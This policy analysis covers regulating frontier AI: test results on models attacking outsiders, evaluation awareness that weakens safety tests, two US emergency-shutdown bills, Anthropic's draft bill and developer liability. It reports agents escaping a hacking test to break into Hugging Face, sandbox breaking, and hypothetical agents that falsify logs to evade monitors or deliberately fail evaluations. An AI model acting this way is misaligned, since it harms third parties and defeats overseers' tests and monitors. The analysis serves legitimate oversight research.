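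When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about situations in which it carried out an attack, it often replied correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A regulator that tested the model by questioning it about right and wrong would therefore have got reassuring answers. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in five of the six other models they compared, though to a lesser extent.

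They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
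| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The July test alone was weak evidence that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed in their tendency to misuse hacking skill. Rates of 60% and 7% across 100 scenarios are stronger evidence, and they support testing for that tendency separately from the skill itself.

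The two zeros at the bottom of the table should not reassure a regulator equally. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly concerned obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might go ahead. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly treated the attack as out of bounds, which is better, provided the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour and would be the same outside a test.

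### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic's newer models look much safer than Mythos 5. The company released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations on November 9, 2026, alongside Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with added safeguards against misuse. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

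But newer models are also better at noticing tests. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had better tendencies or had simply recognised the test's purpose. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

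Even without evaluation awareness, tests can support only limited claims about rare failures. Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.) A company that runs the model 10 million times could still have

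10,000,000 × 0.003 = 30,000 failures.

Most of those might be trivial. But the tester would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the company should expect no more than one failure in its 10 million runs.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet in use. They are not a fair sample if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose it suspects a test in 960 of the 1,000 runs. Only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it has no such suspicion. With no failures in those 40, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 7%, or some 700,000 failures in 10 million runs. If the model recognises every test, the results set no upper limit, and running another million tests of the same kind would not change that.

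This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is, and it might behave the same either way. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for offering almost no estimate of that effect. Anthropic did examine the model's internal activity in its behavioural audits, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a meaningful choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

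The size of the effect could change the conclusion about Mythos 5.2. If awareness prevented all misconduct in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, the 3.1% would have come entirely from the other 57%, where the rate would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%. That is still far below the rate for Mythos 5. If awareness prevented all misconduct in 96% of scenarios, the same calculation gives about 78%, twice the rate for Mythos 5. The 43% and 96% figures come from other tests, so neither result is an estimate of the real rate, but the gap between the results is too large for a regulator to ignore.

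A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse than it would in a real situation. In 89% of AISI's simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if it thought real people were involved. In July, however, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has noted that it is simulated.

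Bad test results are more informative than good ones. A failure shows that the model can behave badly under at least one set of conditions, whereas a clean result might mean that the model behaves well, that it recognised the test, or that it lacked the skill to misbehave.

A company can also search its past runs for failures it was not looking for at the time. After the July incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and evaluations, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found four cases in which Anthropic's models had got into outside systems, or one in 120 million transcripts. But in most of those runs the model may have had no route to an outside system. An earlier scan covered only about 141,000 cybersecurity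 transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model might have had internet access. It found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000, but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A regulator should give more weight to the second rate, because it counts only runs in which a break-in seemed possible.

### Whether misuse evidence is really stronger

Neither misuse nor loss of control has an agreed test, so it may seem odd to demand different kinds of proof for them. Officials have no standard trial of biological uplift that they can order, and no accepted standard for passing one. Hong and colleagues chose a sensible workflow, but another team could choose an easier one and find a larger effect. Tests of a model's propensities are no more settled, and changing the prompt or the tools can change the result.

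The precise numbers from a randomised trial can also make misuse evidence look stronger than it is. Of the three quantities needed to calculate expected attacks, the trial mainly helps estimate the change in the chance of success. The number of attackers and their starting skill remain guesses. The volunteers also differed from attackers in ways that a confidence interval does not account for. They had a free laboratory and did not need to hide what they were doing, which made the work easier, but they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, which made it harder.

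Misuse estimates are far from precise, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean the two risks need the same standard, because they involve different kinds of missing information. The number of people who want to carry out a biological attack doesn't depend on which models companies release. A government could estimate it with help from its intelligence services and use the same estimate for every developer. A model's propensity to misbehave is specific to that model, and further training can change it. An estimate for Mythos 5 was of little use for Mythos 5.1 two months later. Volunteers in a laboratory also have little reason to do badly on purpose, whereas a model may behave well in a test only because it is a test.

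### What a regulator should demand

Rules could require the regulator to show that a model has crossed a threshold before the developer has to do anything, or they could require the developer to show that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 followed a standard between these two, under which the company had to add safeguards unless it could rule out that the model was near the threshold.

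For ordinary safeguards against misuse, "cannot rule out" seems the best of these standards. Proof of danger would come too late, since even a well-run trial was published nine months after Opus 4 launched and was inconclusive. Proof of safety would be hard to obtain for any model good at biology, because the same trial could not exclude a doubling of the success rate.

The consequences of being wrong also favour caution. In the example with 20 attackers, the model adds 0.4 expected successes a year, or $400 million of expected harm if each success does $1 billion. If a regulator thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the model gives that much help, the expected harm is still $40 million a year. Filters are worth having if their cost and the harm to biologists whose legitimate questions they block total less than this. The developer can switch off filters that turn out to be unnecessary,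 but it cannot recall open weights after someone has used them in an attack.

Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a weaker reason for drastic action than for mild action. Keeping a useful model from millions of people does much more damage than filtering a few of its answers, so a regulator should need better evidence for a ban than for a filter. The standard of evidence matters most for emergency shutdown orders, for which bills in Congress would require a specific finding.

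"Cannot rule out" works less well as a threshold for loss of control. Given the results on evaluation awareness, a developer can hardly rule out bad tendencies in any of the most capable agents, so all of them would meet the threshold. That may be acceptable if the threshold triggers only monitoring and limited permissions, but it would not help a regulator decide which models need stricter controls.

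Proof of danger is easier to get for loss of control than for misuse, since one serious failure can provide it. The July test would have justified restrictions on Mythos 5 without any estimate of how often it misbehaves. But if a serious failure were the only accepted proof, each new model would remain unrestricted until it had one. In July a careful maintainer stopped the worst attempt, and AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

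In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic attempts something close to a proof of safety, making eight main claims to argue that the risk from misalignment is low. The third claim is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that shows up across all settings and that the company has not noticed. The sixth is that if they did, catastrophe would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Because the sixth claim offers only modest assurance, the argument depends heavily on the third, which rests partly on tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The company raised its risk rating after the summer's incidents, so evidence can change its assessment, but failures seem to do so more reliably than clean tests can.

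Developers have a better chance of proving that their containment works. Skilled people can attack a sandbox, try an agent's credentials and check whether the monitors raise an alarm. None of this requires the model to behave naturally during a test. AISI drew a similar lesson from July, writing that good containment should not depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries". A regulator could therefore assume that a capable agent might misbehave and require the developer to show that the agent could do little damage if it did. But some agents need wide permissions to do their jobs, and a very capable model might find a weakness that human testers missed.

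Putting that burden on developers is fair because they hold most of the evidence and outsiders bear much of the harm. Unnecessary precautions mainly slow the developer's experiments and use extra computing, such as the 20% that OpenAI's new monitoring adds, whereas wrongly skipping precautions may force another company to rebuild its servers. Placing the burden on the regulator would also reward developers for avoiding tests that could produce proof of danger.

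A developer should not be the only judge of its own evidence. Independent checks need more access for loss of control than for misuse. An outside group with enough money can run an uplift trial on a released model, although it needs the developer's help to switch off the safeguards. To learn why Mythos 5 attacked, AISI needed the model's full reasoning, which companies often show to customers only in summary. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI was sharing them with METR for a separate review. Without such access, a regulator could count how often a model passed its tests but would struggle to find out whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

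## Two bills in Congress on emergency shutdown orders

When the US government wanted to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls, because Congress had never passed a law for stopping a dangerous model. On July 23, House members introduced two bills that would give the government that power. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has one trigger for both misuse and loss of control, and would let the government act before anyone is harmed. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), by Democrat Ted Lieu, has four triggers, which mainly concern loss of control, and would let the government act only after one of them has occurred.

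| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of the cyber-defence agency CISA |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Interference with a shutdown; concealment from monitoring; a "loss-of-control scenario"; harmful conduct that the developer or operator did not intend |
| Harm bar | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage for unintended conduct; none for the other three |
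| Timing | Before or after harm | Only after an incident |
| Training and internal use | Covers both | Mentions neither; an order can stop a model from running, but only at a company that offers its technology to others |
| Duration | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable | No limit |
| Appeal | A hearing at the Commerce Department; a federal court once the order is final | A request to the Secretary within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days |
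| Penalties | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day |

### One trigger or four

The FRONTIER Act adapts its definition of catastrophic risk from California's law. The federal bill adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon for which a model's help counts, so it would cover some of the supervised hacking that California's version seems to leave out. It does not define a cyber weapon, and it counts only help that is not publicly available.

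The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away, so the word "imminent" narrows the definition less than it seems to. A released model that gives novices real help with a pathogen would meet that test today, even if nobody were planning an attack. Courts would probably look for harm that is close, as the ordinary meaning of "imminent" suggests, but a Secretary could cite the literal definition to justify acting early.

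The AI Kill Switch Act defines its triggers mostly by a model's behaviour rather than by harm. Its broadest trigger is the loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor and gaining access to the model's own weights. These are only examples, so the definition could also cover a coding agent that rewrites a test to make its faulty program pass. It might unintentionally include some misuse too, because an agent that robs a bank for a thief is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

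A trigger this broad could apply thousands of times a year. The yearly revision of the bill's coverage cannot change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to amend the law if reports of trivial misbehaviour overwhelmed Homeland Security.

### How an order would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing the order, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if there was no time for it, but would have to explain why in writing.

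If the Secretary serves an order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses on April 15, so a decision on the last possible day, April 10, leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order, which needs a full written finding. If the Secretary misses that date, the developer can use the model again, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts.

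At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, though the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. Until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order that lapsed after 45 days therefore seems to escape ordinary judicial review. The federal district court in Washington would review final orders and could overturn one that was arbitrary or unlawful.

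The Secretary could issue a narrow order that barred only certain customers or uses, or that suspended a model only while a particular safeguard was missing. By default, the order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its output, so the developer could not avoid it by distillation. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so a stranger who had already downloaded the model's weights could keep using them.

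The AI Kill Switch Act has more provisions than the FRONTIER Act for making an order work. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. This would help against both misuse and loss of control, since suspending an account stops a criminal and stopping the model works in either case. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and the agency would verify compliance through audits, inspections or similar checks. The FRONTIER Act doesn't explicitly require developers to be able to shut their models down.

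The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one. If the Secretary of Homeland Security does not answer a company's request for reconsideration within five days, the request fails. The FRONTIER Act would require each order to state the conditions for ending it, and would give the Secretary of Commerce 14 days to answer a developer who claims to have met them.

A company that ignored a 45-day order could owe $450 million under the FRONTIER Act or $900 million under the AI Kill Switch Act. The owner of a very profitable model might consider paying that, so the FRONTIER Act's prison terms could be the stronger deterrent.

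### What the government would know

The government can act before harm occurs only if someone tells it about the danger. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model would both count as critical safety incidents even if they caused no harm, whereas California's law counts them only if they result in death or bodily injury.

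The bill does not define "loss of control", and existing definitions vary so much that a developer might file a report every day or never, depending on which one it used. Since a late report could cost up to $1 million a day, cautious companies would probably report too much, while others would adopt the strictest definition they could defend. The bill would also stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, so California could not add its own if the federal duty turned out to be too narrow.

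The government would also get information from independent verification organisations, which are outside evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. Each "very large" developer would have to hire one to assess its safety practices, including its internal use of models. The evaluator would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found that a model lacked adequate safeguards and posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary for a possible emergency order.

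That referral duty has a gap, because the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits and has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the safeguards count as adequate, and the evaluator would have no duty to refer the model even if the catastrophe were imminent. The Secretary could still halt the model, since the emergency trigger does not depend on benefits, but might not hear of the danger in time.

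The Secretary could also hold the emergency power for about 18 months before any developer had to hire an evaluator. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one.

The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for a report, which is slow for a power meant for emergencies. But it lets the agency issue subpoenas and gives it a general power to investigate, so it would not have to rely entirely on what companies choose to report.

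### A terrorist with a released model

Suppose a man is using a released model to learn how to grow a pathogen, and the developer's monitoring detects this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act immediately if the model's help was not publicly available and the result could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An order would add little if the developer had already closed the man's account and called the police, but it would matter much more if the model's filters had a general flaw and the developer disagreed about the danger.

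However, the bill does not clearly require the company to tell anyone. Its 24-hour alert to law enforcement applies only to reportable incidents, and a catastrophic risk becomes a reportable incident only once harm results. California's law has the same gap. An evaluator might notice the flaw, but only at a very large developer.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security no clear power until after the attack. Even if the man killed 12 people, the company could argue that he, not the model, caused the deaths. The government could reply that the company never intended the model to help him, so the model's answers were unintended conduct that contributed to the deaths. If he killed nine people and did little economic damage, the government could act only by persuading a court that a model answering a criminal's questions was pursuing an unintended goal.

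The bill is partly aimed at misuse. Companies must be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary identify as posing a risk of an incident or of breaking the law. But the bill's only express power to order a suspension depends on an incident having happened.

Neither bill would do much if the man had downloaded the model.

### The July intrusion and the testing exemption

The break-in at Hugging Face killed no one and caused limited costs, so it fell far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe. The Secretary could still have argued that hundreds of agents, loose on the internet and attacking third parties, might do far worse next. The argument would have been strongest during the attack, when neither OpenAI nor the government knew whose agents they were. By the time OpenAI announced its role, it had isolated the research model, and the danger was no longer obviously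 imminent.

The reporting duty might have done more good than the power to stop the model. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, so if the event counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by July 23. A report on the agents that reached the internet during training in May could have been due in early June, about a month before the attack. But OpenAI probably would not have recognised a duty to report in May, since its leaders did not grasp the significance of what one team had noticed.

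The AI Kill Switch Act does not require proof that something worse was coming. The agents pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended and got around restrictions without authorisation. Some of OpenAI's other incidents also look serious enough to count under the Act. The Institute for Law and AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that OpenAI has since admitted that its agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal.

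But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions, and uses an adversarial method to find flaws in an AI system. OpenAI's exercise was designed to meet the first two conditions and arguably met the third. Once the agents left the closed network, however, they were no longer in a controlled environment, and they attacked a real company.

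The phrase "other structured testing" is harder for the government to overcome because the bill does not define it. A hacking exercise with set tasks and automatic scoring is structured testing on almost any reading. The government would have to argue that the attack fell outside the test even though it happened during the test. It could point out that the test's structure did not include Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that the exemption covers the whole exercise, including the parts that went wrong.

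The government's reading seems better. An exemption for tests makes sense because developers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or deceiving their monitors, and should not have to report each time they succeed. That reason does not apply when the model breaks into a third party's servers. But a company facing a fine of up to $2 million a day for an unfiled report would have good reason to take the question to court. The argument for an exemption would be even stronger for the UK AI Security Institute's July test, in which a model attacked a real software project but nothing escaped, because the testers had provided the internet access.

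The exemption may reflect when Lieu's staff wrote it. The posted text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, and few people outside the industry then had reason to see a safety test as a likely source of attacks. A short amendment could limit the exemption to conduct that stays inside the test environment and affects nobody outside it.

The events in May might fall under the bill as it stands, because they occurred during training, not testing. The 15-day reporting deadline would have passed in mid-June. But the bill does not make clear whether it covers unreleased models, so OpenAI could also have argued that it did not apply.

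### A model that hides an ability

Suppose an engineering agent at an AI company breaks into a protected database and uses the data to finish its task faster. It then edits the log so that the company's monitor records nothing unusual. No one is harmed, and an engineer discovers the edit a week later.

This is a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, which lists concealment of a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring mechanism and sets no minimum level of seriousness. The company would have to report it, and Homeland Security could order a response "proportionate" to the incident. The department could easily defend an order to restrict the agent's permissions, but not one to shut down a model with millions of users over one altered log.

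The testing exemption causes more trouble here than in the July case. Developers mostly learn what a model can do from tests, so hiding an ability from them would mainly involve performing badly on a test. The bill exempts concealment during structured testing, so a company could discover that its model had deliberately failed a hacking evaluation and not have to report it.

The FRONTIER Act handles this case better for reporting but worse for action. Like California's law, it exempts deception only in evaluations designed to elicit deception, and a hacking test is not designed for that. A deliberately poor score could therefore be reportable if it deceived the developer in a way that subverted the developer's controls and demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. An evaluator might also have to withdraw its earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate. But an emergency order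 would be hard to justify unless the hidden ability pointed to mass harm.

The two bills therefore leave different gaps. The FRONTIER Act can be used to stop a terrorist from getting a model's help before an attack, but it gives no clear emergency power over a model that is deceiving its developer and has not yet caused serious harm. The AI Kill Switch Act covers such deception if it happens outside a test, but does little about a terrorist's use of a model until people have died.

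### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, uses the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act, but a judge would have to rule before a model could be stopped. The company had been asking for stronger federal rules since June, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

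According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) objected that these thresholds would exclude a risk of $999 million in damage and 49 deaths. The same complaint applies to the FRONTIER Act.

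The main difference was in procedure. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

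Other critics focused on the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by letting evaluators lose their licences if their methods prove inadequate. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, argued that a federal law that displaces state safety laws should at least be able to change over time. The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

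Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in a few respects, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research. The first two would have been relevant in July.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics a few days later in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that halting a model is a substantial power that needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed. He thought it was probably time to re-evaluate the harm thresholds. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

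Cimino compared the proposed court process to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that under American workplace law the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer first. He thinks the comparison supports stopping a model first and arguing about it afterwards.

No revised text appears to have become public. Amodei's November essay outlined principles for legislation instead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that any federal bill should mainly be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, which is a clear change from the draft. Amodei also wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". Something would usually look wrong long before there was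 an imminent risk of 50 casualties.

### How high the bar should be

The best argument for a high bar is that officials could misuse an emergency power. They could threaten to shut down a company's main product, even for a few weeks, to win concessions unrelated to safety. Hashim suggests that Anthropic wrote its draft with this in mind, having been the target of "a capricious executive branch". The AI Kill Switch Act is especially open to this because most of its triggers require no harm. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find some agent that had disobeyed an instruction, although a court could still decide that a full shutdown was disproportionate.

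Shutdowns also hurt people who did nothing wrong. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, every customer lost it for 19 days. As hospitals, banks and utilities come to depend on AI models, a sudden shutdown order could be dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore directs the Secretary, when setting the technical requirements, to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and options such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

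The argument for a lower bar is that an order to a developer works only while the developer still controls the model. If a model has copied its weights to servers in another country, the copy will keep running even if the developer complies fully. An order issued only once the harm is certain could therefore be too late to stop a loss of control. An order against misuse can also come too late, because switching off a model does not take back the instructions it has already given. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that the usual weighing of harms against benefits suits dangers that people can recover from, but some mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent.

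The amount of disruption depends heavily on what the order stops. If an order costs C, and would prevent a harm of size H that has a probability p of occurring, it is worth giving when

p > C / H

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and withdrawing a popular model for 45 days would cost its users and developer $2 billion. The Secretary should act if the probability of the catastrophe is above 20%. If the model is unreleased and suspending its internal use would cost only $100 million, the threshold falls to 1%. These numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that the order would work, but the difference between 20% and 1% shows why a single threshold would not suit every order.

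A legislature could therefore require more evidence for withdrawing a released model than for briefly restricting internal use. This would partly separate misuse from loss of control without naming either, because a model that only its developer uses poses mainly a loss-of-control risk. The FRONTIER Act already allows orders of different breadth, but it requires an imminent catastrophe for all of them. Congress could sensibly add a power to restrict internal use for a short time after a model escapes containment or evades its monitors, even if the government could not show that 50 people were in danger.

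A lower bar for short orders would also make early court review more important. The FRONTIER Act allows 45 days without ordinary review, which is easier to accept when an official must point to a threatened catastrophe than when an altered log is enough to trigger an order. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a week, while it stayed in force, would address much of Anthropic's concern without giving a dangerous model time to do damage.

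### Where the bills stand

Both bills are still before the House. If Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

If Congress wanted both powers, it would have to reconcile the two bills. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. Homeland Security could presumably still act on a minor incident, because its order would not be based on a threatened catastrophe. But if a model resisted shutdown and was about to cause mass harm, the developer could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had the authority to stop it.

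## Liability for a misused model and for one that acts on its own

An emergency order is meant to stop a model before it does harm. Liability rules determine who pays afterwards, and the prospect of paying may also make developers more careful. Two hypothetical cases show how differently the usual rules treat misuse and loss of control.

In the toxin case, a man with a paid account finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a released model's safeguards. He uses the answers to make a toxin and puts it in the food at a conference. Three people die and 20 fall ill. The losses come to $60 million, and the man has $40,000. In the intrusion case, a developer's agent leaves its network during a hacking test and breaks into an uninvolved software company, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The company spends $10 million on repairs and investigators.

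### Negligence and a stranger's crime

The victims in both cases could sue the developer for negligence. Under American law, they would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The poisoning victims could also sue the man, but he could pay less than 0.1% of their losses.

The man's crime is the main obstacle to holding the developer liable in the toxin case. Courts don't usually make people pay for strangers' crimes, and a deliberate crime can break the legal chain between one person's carelessness and the harm. The exception is a crime that the careless person should have foreseen. A landlord who leaves a street door broken after a series of burglaries may be liable for the next one. AI developers would struggle to call a poisoning unforeseeable, since several have published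 thresholds for help with chemical weapons. The lawsuit would therefore depend mostly on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

That test may be easier for developers to pass than it sounds. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts examine the precautions people took, and rarely the activity itself. After a car accident, in his example, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. By the same logic, a developer that did the standard training and testing would probably escape liability for a jailbreak, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

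Weil quotes a letter to California lawmakers in which Anthropic proposed a similar standard. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else partly caused it. Weil objects that best practices may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make these models safe.

The families must also show that the man would have failed without the model. Suppose that a model raises the chance of success for someone like him from 1% to 3%. One in three successes with the model would then have happened anyway, so the probability that the model made the difference is

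(3 − 1) / 3 = 67%.

Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so the families could succeed on this point. If the model raised the chance only to 1.5%, the probability would be 33%, and they would need better evidence. The probability exceeds 50% only if the model more than doubled the chance, and the 2025 uplift trial could neither establish nor rule out a doubling for novices. The man's chat logs might settle the matter by showing that he was stuck on a step until the model helped him, but the developer holds them.

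Causation is much simpler in the intrusion case because no criminal intervenes between the developer and the harm, and the agent's activity records show what it did. The software company would argue that a careful developer would have contained and monitored the agent. But the company's losses are mostly money spent, and American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence between strangers. They have also disagreed about whether damaged data counts as property.

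Hacking claims face a different problem because they require intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, but nobody at the developer meant to enter the software company's servers. If a human tester employed by the developer had broken in to finish the exercise, the developer might have been liable for the tester's wrong, even if the tester had ignored orders. Courts have no settled way to apply that rule to an AI agent, which is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong. A court could treat the agent's goal as the developer's intent, but the developer's staff had not chosen that goal and may not have known about it.

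### The case for strict liability

Strict liability makes a defendant pay without proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He proposes that courts treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands the same way.

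This would help the software company a great deal, because it would not have to prove carelessness or intent. Its case also resembles the tiger case, since something dangerous got out and harmed a stranger who had no part in the activity. The toxin case fits less well. Traditionally, someone who stores explosives may be liable even if a stranger carelessly sets them off, but his liability is much less clear if a stranger steals them to bomb a bank.

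In 2005, Congress explicitly shielded gun manufacturers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products. Weil thinks the comparison with AI is weak, because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. This difference is a good reason to hold developers liable for poor safeguards, but a weaker reason to hold them liable when their safeguards were as good as anyone could make.

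The best argument for strict liability in both cases is that it affects whether a developer releases a model at all. Suppose a release would earn $50 million a year but cause $100 million a year in expected harm, and filters costing $5 million a year would cut the harm to $60 million. Under negligence, the developer adds the filters, owes nothing for the remaining harm and keeps $45 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $60 million in damages, more than the release earns, so it holds the model back until it finds better safeguards.

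Holding back is the right result only if the $50 million reflects the model's value to everyone. A biology model might help researchers find drugs worth far more than they pay for access, and strict liability could then keep a useful model off the market. Weil answers that customers can pay higher prices for models whose benefits exceed the risks, but the patients who would benefit are not the developer's customers. The objection matters less for a hacking test, since most of the direct benefit goes to the developer.

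### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

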